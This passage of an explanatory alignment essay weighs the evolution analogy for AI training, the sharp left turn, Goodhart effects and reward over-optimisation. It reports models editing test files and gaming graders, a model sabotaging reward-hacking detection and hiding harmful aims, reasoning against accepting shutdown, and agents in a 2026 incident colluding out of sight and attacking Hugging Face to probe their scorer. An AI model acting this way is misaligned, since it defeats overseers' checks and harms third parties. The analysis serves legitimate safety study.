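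Yudkowsky anticipates this sort of objection and replies that people who prefer other evidence are citing cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and ignoring the one warning that fits. That is a good reason for caution, especially if, as he believes, the first serious failure would be the last, but one case can't show how often such failures happen. The strong conclusion has to rest mainly on his theory that competence has a simple common core, which optimisation readily finds, while wanting the right thing has none. Human evolution is an example of what that theory predicts, but it could be an exception if the theory is wrong.

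Even if other aims were nearly universal, they might not lead to very different behaviour. Sotala and one of his critics discussed this using the example of smallpox eradication, which no earlier generation could have attempted. The critic argued that people use reasoning to decide how to act on abstract drives such as curiosity and the fear of death, so their behaviour can change completely while the drives stay the same. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the wish to end a disease and might have celebrated the doctors. He thought that if an AI's drives carried over to new situations in this way, people would generally still be happy with the result.

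But an ancient human who admired vaccines is the wrong judge for the analogy, because that person shares the drives that produced them. A developer is in the position of natural selection, outside the system and able to judge it only by its behaviour. The same human curiosity helped produce vaccines, which were a great success in terms of fitness, and the contraceptive pill, which was not.

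## How AI training differs from biological evolution

The third premise of the argument from human evolution was that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that explain why people don't pursue fitness. People don't pursue it because they inherited drives that merely accompanied reproduction, and because technology separated those drives from reproduction faster than selection could respond. A difference between AI training and evolution matters here only if it removes one of these causes, and most differences don't.

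### Two levels of learning

The comparison between AI training and evolution requires three things. First, there must be both an outer algorithm, such as evolution or gradient descent, and an inner one, the brain or the trained model, a distinction Byrnes draws in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Second, the outer algorithm must do most of the design work. Third, the inner algorithm must be intelligent without further help from the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without any further evolution.

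Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these features, because he thinks engineers will write the learning algorithm themselves. People designed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding generations of prototypes, and they wrote every well-known learning algorithm by hand. He also argues that automated search works best for algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms meet neither condition, since they may run for weeks on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple ideas.

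The length of each run also limits what a search could find. If every candidate mind needed a year to develop before anyone could score it, a project would get perhaps dozens of bits of information from its scores. That is enough to adjust a few settings in a design made by people, but not to invent a new kind of mind.

On this view, a lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the opposite match, in which gradient descent corresponds to evolution and a lifetime of learning corresponds to what a model picks up from its prompt. The two comparisons line up like this:

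| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers, perhaps with an automated search over a few settings |
| Genome | The model's parameters | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning from the prompt | The training run |
| An adult's thinking | The model's work on a task | The model's work on a task |

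Neither column fits a language model perfectly. Engineers wrote the training code, as in the right-hand column, but nobody wrote the methods a trained model uses to learn from its prompt. Byrnes thought the comparison with evolution might hold in one case, if the outer algorithm produced a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can also extend it indefinitely by itself. He doubted that this would happen, partly because learning how to study a textbook is of little use to a model that has already learned its contents.

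In 2021, GPT-3 already had the knowledge but could not extend it without limit. Later models trained with RL, such as R1, use long written reasoning to solve problems they cannot answer from stored knowledge alone. This moves language models towards the case Byrnes thought unlikely, although he still expects AGI to come from a different kind of system.

### Reward circuits and finished policies

Quintin Pope argued that RL shapes behaviour more directly than natural selection did. Natural selection could change only the genes, which specify reward circuits and rules for learning, and each brain then learned its behaviour from its own experience. RL changes the policy itself, so if a coding model starts inserting fake results, the developer can penalise that behaviour directly. Natural selection could only produce a slightly different learner, whose behaviour would develop as it grew up.

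When a modern child eats ice cream, a reward circuit responds, and the child's brain changes so that the child wants more. People did not learn this preference on the savannah and then carry it into the modern world. Pope therefore sees ancient and modern people as two training runs of the same learning system on different data, rather than one trained system moved to a new setting. The child does what its reward circuits reinforced, so this is not an example of a learner ending up with the wrong goal.

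In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent that ran past the coin had the same parameters as at the end of its training. So goal misgeneralisation does occur in trained networks, but human history is a poor example of it and CoinRun is a better one.

A defender of the comparison can answer that Pope has only moved the failure to the reward circuits. The genes that specify these circuits have changed little since humans lived on the savannah, but the circuits no longer lead to the same results now that people buy food in supermarkets. A developer could have the same problem if they wrote a reward program and let a model keep learning from it in new surroundings. But the lesson would then be about badly chosen rewards, which the developer could inspect and rewrite, and it would tell us much less about a model whose training has finished.

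### What each difference changes

Byrnes puts the genome at under a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is less than one bit of genetic information for every 12,000 synapses. He later added that the number of synapses is an unreliable guide to how much a brain stores, because synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. But he thinks that even on very conservative assumptions, people learn almost everything they know after conception.

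A language model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, and training can adjust all of it. A genome has little room to describe an idea like "having descendants" using concepts that a brain only acquires years later, but it can attach a reward to a sensor on the tongue. Training can reinforce behaviour that depends on concepts the model already has, such as honesty or a user's intention, and a goal built on a concept should survive a change of surroundings better than one built on the taste of food. The extra capacity weakens the argument from evolution, but it also leaves room for thousands of narrow habits that no genome could hold, including habits fitted to one particular grader.

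The best-known difference is that evolution relies on random mutations, while AI training calculates its updates. This difference probably matters least for motives, because natural selection can also climb a gradient. *Genes did misalignment first*, by an evolutionary biologist, credits Oly Sourbut with identifying conditions under which the two processes are equivalent.

The two processes may still find different kinds of solution. A mutation can occur just as easily when its effects depend on a long chain of steps, such as protein folding, brain growth and twenty years of behaviour. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so gradient descent favours calculations that fit within those layers. Some critics infer that a hidden planner is unlikely to form inside such a network. This argument was more persuasive before developers trained models to reason in writing.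 A model that writes thousands of tokens can carry out a much longer calculation because it can use earlier tokens to choose later ones.

AI training provides feedback more often than evolution does, and provides it while the model is still learning. At 20 years per generation, 100,000 years allows about 5,000 rounds of selection, while R1-Zero's single training run had about twice as many updates. The difference in timing is more important. If a young animal starts to learn something that will ruin its chances of reproducing, natural selection doesn't correct it during its life and only shrinks its lineage afterward. A developer can correct a model in the middle of training, before a bad habit has spread to everything else. This makes stray drives less likely to last, at least where someone notices them, which weakens the argument from evolution. But more feedback also gives a model far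 more opportunities than any animal had to learn what the scorer rewards, which strengthens the worry about score-seekers.

Developers can also look ahead. They choose the training data, inspect a model's internal activity, test it in a simulated environment and start again if they dislike the result. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding than natural selection. Even Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), concedes that people who can foresee the difficulties have a better chance than natural selection did, though he denies that the methods proposed so far are good enough. Given that concession, the example of human evolution shows what happens without foresight, and the dispute is now about how much foresight developers have.

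The last difference is where training starts. Pre-training gives a model an enormous record of what people value and why, and evolution had no such record to start from. In a comment on Byrnes's later review, one reader listed court judgments, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes that include other people's reactions, and contrasted them with the crude desires for food and comfort that humans inherited. Soares had already explained that this kind of record doesn't reassure him, because a system can know what someone wants without wanting it. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he argued that a much cleverer chimpanzee would be no more likely than a much cleverer squirrel to replace its hunger with a plan for maximising its fitness.

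He is right about that, but squirrels and chimpanzees did not learn by imitating the writing of people who cared about fitness. A pre-trained model has learned to produce text in which people act on their values, so it has learned patterns of behaviour as well as facts. Human text is full of ambition and rivalry, so a language model could learn to seek dominance by imitation even if selection never favoured it. *The Selfish Machine* recounts Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's 2019 argument that AI has no reason to develop drives for dominance because natural selection did not produce it, and notes that others consider this false reassurance.

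### The sharp left turn

These differences concern the first cause of the human result, the mismatch between drives and fitness. The second cause, speed, underlies the sharp left turn. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* describes this as capabilities generalising across many domains while alignment fails to keep up.

Soares gives the example of an invented developer, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English. It also trains the AI to let designated characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes good at subjects far outside its training, such as biotechnology. Its accurate reasoning carries over to these subjects, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

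Soares explains this in much the same way as Yudkowsky. He argues that tasks of every kind correct a system's bad reasoning, while nothing similar corrects its goal. He compares getting better at reasoning to sliding into a well, because a system that gets partway tends to go further. He also thinks that better reasoning itself undermines a system's trained acceptance of shutdown. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it after being switched off, and the better it reasons, the more clearly it will see that accepting shutdown gets in the way.

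None of this requires an AI to improve its own design. Soares points out that people cannot rewrite their own brains, yet they far outperform other animals. With machines, they fly faster and higher and carry heavier cargo than any other species, and he sees this as an abrupt change in the history of life.

He admits that good behaviour in present models gives him little reason to change his mind, because he expects it before the sharp turn. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could persuade him otherwise, as might seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn, but he cannot specify those thresholds in advance. His theory therefore relies heavily on the human case, the only sharp turn anyone has observed.

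### What culture did for human learning

Pope's main objection is that the human turn had a particular cause, which AI training lacks. In most species, he says, each generation goes through the same cycle:

1. The animals are born and learn throughout their lives, in billions of small steps.
2. They die, and nearly everything they learned is lost.
3. The genes of those that reproduced more become slightly more common, and the next generation starts learning again from the beginning.

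Humans changed the second step. They taught some of what they knew to their children, who could add to it and teach their own.

Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture accumulates information than genes do. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection completes one round. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, each generation passes on the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates, which makes culture about 100,000 times faster. This assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one round of selection, which nobody can verify. But if an update were worth only a hundredth as much, culture would still be about a thousand times faster.

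So human abilities took off because culture began to preserve some of the vast amount of learning that had been going to waste. Individual brains need not have improved suddenly. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the parameters, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the code. A new model may start from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering everything they had learned would not cause a leap.

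Pope says that to repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignored human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and then leave it unsupervised. He considers this a foolish way to build a capable system, even if safety is ignored.

In one respect, current practice looks more like step 2 than Pope allows. A deployed model may spend hours working out how a company's software behaves, but most of what it learns is lost when the session ends unless someone saves notes or trains on the transcript. Over millions of such sessions, a lot of learning is lost. Its value is hard to estimate because many sessions rediscover the same things, but a reliable way to retain it would remove a bottleneck rather like the one culture removed.

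Soares anticipated the objection about culture a year before Pope made it. He listed the suggestion that humans pulled ahead merely by inventing culture, and that nothing embedded in an existing culture could pull ahead of us in the same way. He chose not to argue with it, and said only that people who don't believe in a hard problem won't tackle it. This reply is inadequate because Pope's explanation, if correct, removes the evidence for expecting a sudden turn.

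### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes replied more fully in 2025 in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions, but thinks Pope has explained only part of the human case. He argues that progress in evolution or science requires new variations, selection of the better ones, and accumulation, so that later variations build on earlier successes. Culture lets people transmit ideas, but they also have to judge which ideas are worth transmitting, or nonsense accumulates from one generation to the next.

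Some of that judgement comes from experiments, and some from what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. For most of history, mathematicians also had no software to check their proofs. Pope suggested that AI would need to gather new data to extend its abilities into new fields. Byrnes calls this way of measuring the limit "complete nonsense", because discernment determines which data are worth collecting and what to make of them.

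Software can replace discernment where it can check the answer. For example, DeepSeek used all three ingredients when it trained R1 on the best of the model's own answers. But no program can check a military strategy or a moral theory in the same way. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet run the whole loop to any significant degree, because what they worked out accumulated only within one session or through training that humans arranged. He added that this might soon change.

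Byrnes's critics suggest that human discernment may be worse than he thinks. He imagines a cynic who says that the fields without clear tests, such as economics and moral philosophy, are the ones that have made little progress in fifty years. A commenter adds religion, where the best predictor of people's beliefs is the religion they were born into. Byrnes thinks the cynic has a point but overstates it. If the cynic is mostly right, an AI working without outside checks would accumulate confident errors, and its abilities would grow quickly only in fields with good tests.

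Pope and Byrnes both think, for different reasons, that AI systems doing AI research would not directly restore the resemblance to human evolution. Pope accepts that such systems could speed up progress sharply once they contribute more than human researchers do. But he points out that ancient humans never redesigned their own brains, so this would be a new process rather than a repeat of human evolution. He also expects existing safety methods to keep working after most improvements in capability. He compared eight alignment techniques with eleven capability advances, such as better optimisers and longer training on good text, and predicted no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. He did not run experiments to check this, though he noted that anyone could test the pairs.

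Byrnes compares an AI that builds better AIs to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without doing this, with basically the same brains. The AI counterpart to those humans would be a system that keeps the same design while it makes discoveries, learns from them, and moves on to questions its makers never considered. A research agent that ran one experiment after another and updated itself on the results would fit this description, but one that wrote better training code for humans to review would not, however much it sped up progress.

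Pope treats this second possibility, a system that refines its own training data, as the riskier of the two, because unexpected feedback loops could lead it away from human values. Both men therefore think that AI which learns from its own results deserves concern, and they disagree less than it first appears. Pope expects such AI to lack the enormous amount of wasted learning that made the human transition so abrupt, and he expects that developers will be able to experiment as it develops. Byrnes thinks the transition could be gradual and still end with a system operating far outside the conditions it was trained in.

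### A designer who was surprised

To avoid relying on evolution, Byrnes imagines a demigod, Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a sensible set of innate drives, tested them in Africa, corrected the mistakes she found, and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, and others explore imaginary landscapes on a screen at home.

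The story answers several of the objections. Ev had foresight, ran tests and revised her design, so she is more like an engineer than like natural selection. Her creations still surprised her because they changed their own surroundings in ways she had not thought to test. But Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a model as it works, examine its internal activity and stop it. Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a difference.

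He doubts it will last. An AI that runs a company has to deal with problems nobody foresaw, so its owners cannot approve every idea in advance without losing most of the benefit. He makes the same point about plans to have AI solve the alignment problem. Better tools might make human researchers 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require the autonomy that the research is supposed to make safe.

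Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities, the opposite of a sharp left turn. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If training can give an AI preferences like that, they will already apply to abilities the AI doesn't have yet.

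This depends on what underlies the AI's preference. A model that avoids causing plagues because it cares about people will apply the preference to a new technology, while one that has learned to refuse certain words may not. One commenter on Byrnes's review observed that people still avoid injury, even though cars are nothing like the dangers of the savannah, and expected AI training to reinforce "don't kill humans" as heavily. People kept their aversion to pain because injury still hurts. The drives that went astray were those for which people found a substitute, so a developer would want to know which of a model's goals have easy substitutes.

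### One human life as a model for training

If training corresponds to a lifetime, the relevant evidence is how people's values develop as they grow up. Pope thinks this is much more informative than evolution, although he adds that evolution provides very little evidence. Brains and neural networks both learn from a stream of experience, and the learning changes the system that acts.

The comparison makes reward look less alarming. Byrnes does not want cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate his brain's reward system, and he says that any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts otherwise is wrong. People who have never taken a drug have not had a craving for it reinforced, and they can foresee how addiction would harm the things they care about. Similarly, a model that has never tampered with its score will not necessarily want to.

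A person, however, can avoid the first dose of a drug, while a model in RL training makes millions of varied attempts at tasks the developer chose. If one attempt happens to find an exploit, the update reinforces it whether or not it fits the model's earlier values. Whole societies are closer to the model's situation. Byrnes thinks that, given time and technology, cultures often drift towards things that satisfy innate drives more directly, from ice cream to social media and virtual friends. Another commenter replied that societies sometimes notice and recover, as many did with smoking.

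Comparing training with a human lifetime also leaves out what people are born with. Byrnes traces people's deepest values to innate social drives, which evolved in humans and which a language model doesn't have. He considers giving AI such drives and then accepting whatever it comes to want, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next, but he does not think current training does this by default. A language model may get a substitute for these drives from human text. Comparing training with evolution or with a lifetime can't settle whether imitated kindness is as durable as human kindness, because no animal learned its social behaviour from text.

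Byrnes expected difficult inner alignment problems whether AI training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime. He thought the lifetime comparison was more likely to hold, and wanted researchers to prepare for the problems it implies.

### Whether the comparison predicts anything else

Some critics argue that if evolution were a good guide to the motives of trained networks, it would also help answer more ordinary questions about them, such as why one variant of gradient descent works better than another. They cannot think of a case where it has. The brain has been a more useful comparison, since it inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which an agent relearns from stored memories.

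Defenders of the comparison point to several parallels. A network can fit its training data too closely, just as a species can become too specialised for its habitat. A network trained on a second task may lose its ability to do the first, as animals that move into caves lose their eyesight. Training a network to resist attacks often lowers its ordinary performance, and normal bacteria often outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when no antibiotic is present. Critics answer that parallels are easy to find once the results are known, and that most of these hold for almost any process of gradual adaptation.

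The work on trait hitchhiking weakened the objection, because thinking in terms of selection yielded a useful prediction about a trained network. But that prediction was about which measurable traits spread over a short run. It does not bear on whether a capable model would keep its goals in a new environment, which is the prediction the argument from evolution depends on.

### The differences compared

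"Weakens" and "strengthens" in this table refer to the argument that a trained AI will probably not pursue what its developers trained it for.

| Difference | Direction | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection changes genes for a learner, while training changes the finished policy | Weakens it, because developers can correct behaviour directly | Buckman, who matches gradient descent with evolution |
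| The genome holds under a gigabyte, while training adjusts every parameter | Weakens it, because goals can rest on learned concepts | Soares, who says that understanding a goal does not supply the motive |
| Mutations are random, while gradient descent calculates its updates | Mostly affects speed | Critics who think the two favour different kinds of solution |
| Selection acts across lifetimes, while RL scores each attempt | Weakens the case for stray drives but strengthens the case for score-seeking | Byrnes, who doubts that close correction will continue once AI works autonomously |
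| Developers can choose data, inspect and retry | Weakens it | Soares and Byrnes, who accept the difference but doubt that it is enough |
| Language models start from human text | Weakens it overall, though the text also contains bad examples | Soares, who gives little weight to correct moral answers |
| Most animal learning died with the animal until human culture preserved some of it | Weakens the case for a sudden leap | Byrnes, who says that judgement and accumulation mattered as well as transmission |

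## Selecting on an imperfect measure of success

However much AI training differs from evolution, it strengthens whatever raises the reward, and the reward is usually a proxy, meaning a stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, developers may reward code for passing a set of tests when they want code that works, or use a reward model to estimate a contractor's opinion. Even a proxy that is accurate in nearly every case can be dangerous to select on, because selection favors the highest scores, and some of those are mistakes.

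### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer has a model make many attempts at a task and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the attempt's true quality plus an error. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0, and about two-thirds of attempts fall between −1 and +1.

In the first version of the example, the error is random noise with the same spread as quality and no connection to it. In the second, the score equals quality exactly, except that one attempt in a thousand tampers with the scoring program. Such an attempt always scores 10, and its true quality is no better than average. The winner then has these average values:

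| Attempts compared | Score with noise | True quality with noise | Score with a rare exploit | True quality with a rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With noise, half of the winner's score is error. Choosing from more attempts still gives a better result, but the result falls further short of its score. With the exploit, quality rises at first and then collapses as it becomes more likely that at least one attempt has tampered with the scoring. The chance of this is about 10% among 100 attempts, 63% among 1,000, and close to 100% among 10,000.

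A developer who tested both scores on ordinary attempts would probably choose the wrong one, the score with the exploit. Over all attempts, its correlation with quality is 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the noisy score.

The decline therefore requires errors much larger than the real differences in quality, and enough selection to find them. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that whether a measure still tracks the goal among the top scorers depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 and the errors follow a bell curve, their formula implies that the measure tracks the goal until one selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If large errors are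 much more common, as under a power law, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14%. In that case, safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. Most of their results assume that the error is unrelated to true quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and gives a case in which the goal is at its lowest when the proxy is at its highest, and falls faster when large errors are rarer. The link between error and quality can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors. In coding the two are obviously linked, since a model that can tamper with the tests doesn't need to write working code.

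### Organisms that met the letter of the rule

Researchers in digital evolution ran into this problem decades ago. They use programs that copy, mutate and select simulated organisms or pieces of code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers. In 1994 Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

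GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, selected candidates by how many tests they passed. The tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and the other candidates got perfect scores.

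None of these organisms or programs had any notion of a score, so a system can game a measure without wanting to do well on it.

The researchers could usually fix the fault. Sims let his creatures settle before he began measuring their speed. But a fix could create a new loophole. Peter Krcah selected creatures for jumping, measured by the height of their centre of gravity, and some became tall towers that didn't move. He then switched to measuring the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung their foot into the air. A group of physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon gave up after two rounds, because each result violated a different law of physics.

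Charles Ofria's case is closer to current worries about AI. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs. When he made those inputs match the normal environment's, the organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

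Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories don't show how often selection goes wrong. The researchers do say, from experience, that surprises in their field probably come most often from a gap between the intended criterion and the actual one.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by RL or by picking the answer the proxy scored highest out of up to 60,000. With more optimisation,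 the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They described the gold score R with two formulas. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects how much true quality the optimisation gains at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance.

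Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and his co-authors tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in GRPO. The penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

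Independent bell-curve noise can't explain these curves, because true quality would keep rising if noise were the only error. Gao and colleagues attribute them mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same RL formula to methods that train directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

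A real developer has no gold curve to watch and needs to know in advance when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Moving the model further than about log M therefore adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also implies that safety improves slowly with more data. If one ignores the constants, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

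Both experiments understate the problem in one respect. They use the gold model in place of people, so they don't measure the error added by a human rater who prefers answers that merely look right.

### Rewarding the whole route

A program that checks answers avoids the errors of a learned reward, but it usually checks only the outcome. Suppose a coding task is impossible because its tests contain a mistake, and one of eight attempts edits the test file so that everything passes. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the seven honest ones get 0. The GRPO formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38.

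The update then makes every step of the cheating attempt more likely, including the search for the test file, the edit, and the closing claim that the bug is fixed. It also makes every step of the honest attempts less likely, even one in which the model stopped and reported the broken test.

If the task had been easy and the other seven attempts had solved it honestly, all eight would have scored 1 and the cheating attempt would have had no advantage. Impossible tasks therefore reinforce cheating much more than easy ones do, since no honest attempt can score 1. Each exploit that RL reinforces also makes the next one more likely, which doesn't happen when picking the best of a fixed pool.

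Unlike a hitchhiking trait, the exploit itself produces the score. The false closing message, which no test reads, does hitchhike on the exploit.

Helen Toner said that laboratories train models on tens of thousands of graded tasks, perhaps hundreds of thousands, which is too many to check each one for loopholes. They also train models to be persistent, and she expects a very persistent model to look for ways to cheat when it cannot do a task.

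### From gaming tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pre-trained model knowledge of several exploits, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. One exploit made a program exit with the success code before any test could fail. They then trained the model with RL in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these exploits worked there, and it learned to use them.

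Other misbehaviour increased at about the same time, although the reward never targeted it. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning that hid harmful aims behind a show of good ones. It also cooperated with people who had malicious plans. In another test, as a coding agent on a safety research project, in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage work meant to detect reward hacking.

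Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it acted with tools. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did making the safety training more varied. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during RL that this cheating was acceptable. With a one-line change of this kind to its instructions, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

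The likely explanation is that pre-training text associates cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. Rewarding a model for an exploit it interprets as forbidden may strengthen a general pattern of acting badly, whereas a permitted exploit is more like a move in a game. Both versions of the training rewarded the same exploits, so if this explanation is right, the reward alone does not determine what the model learns.

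The experiment shows that gaming a narrow measure can cause much broader harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and chose environments vulnerable to them. Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating itself, so a company whose model cheats on nearly every vulnerable task still doesn't have working code.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

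In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

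Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to reconstruct the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained each string. They spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper with this check. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scorer, not an attempt to steal answers.

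OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had, and their later efforts did not improve their scores.

This resembles the o3 experiments, in which behaviour depended on what a model believed about its grader, but it isn't a clear case of score-seeking. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to get information for the others. Many of them thought they could no longer get a passing score, so they had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped. METR attributes part of their behaviour to a general inclination to help their peers.

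OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides some evidence that RL was involved. During a training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI's monitors found complex cheating increasingly often, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code. The training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

The same account lists other causes. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI believes that training models to work together in other settings led to the unauthorised communication. Agents also took on goals suggested by other agents. Finally, the tests lacked the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In a later evaluation, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced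 the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even if RL taught the agents to cheat, the test conditions greatly affected how far they went.

Neither report supports blaming RL as firmly as the Hindustan Times did. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. There was also no comparison with a differently trained model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough inquiry would reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The Anthropic experiment makes it plausible that reinforced cheating played a part in July, but that experiment involved a different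 model and different training.

### Narrower models or better graders

In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames such incidents on how laboratories train their models. He argues that RL relentlessly optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. He adds that developers retrain the same large model for each new kind of task, so every metric may distort its behaviour on other tasks. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models or applications confined to a single domain such as legal work.

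Acemoglu suspects that the distortion exists but says nobody can know for sure. The Anthropic experiment supports his suspicion, since rewards for passing coding tests led to sabotage and deception elsewhere. But inoculation prompting removed most of that damage without improving the metric, so narrow metrics can't be the whole explanation.

His remedies are less convincing. Simple metrics are often the easiest to game, as Sims found when he measured average speed. Confining a model to one domain would limit how far a distortion could spread, but the agents in July had narrow cybersecurity tasks, and the skills those tasks required were enough to break into another company. Confinement seems more promising for legal drafting than for work that gives a model access to other computers.

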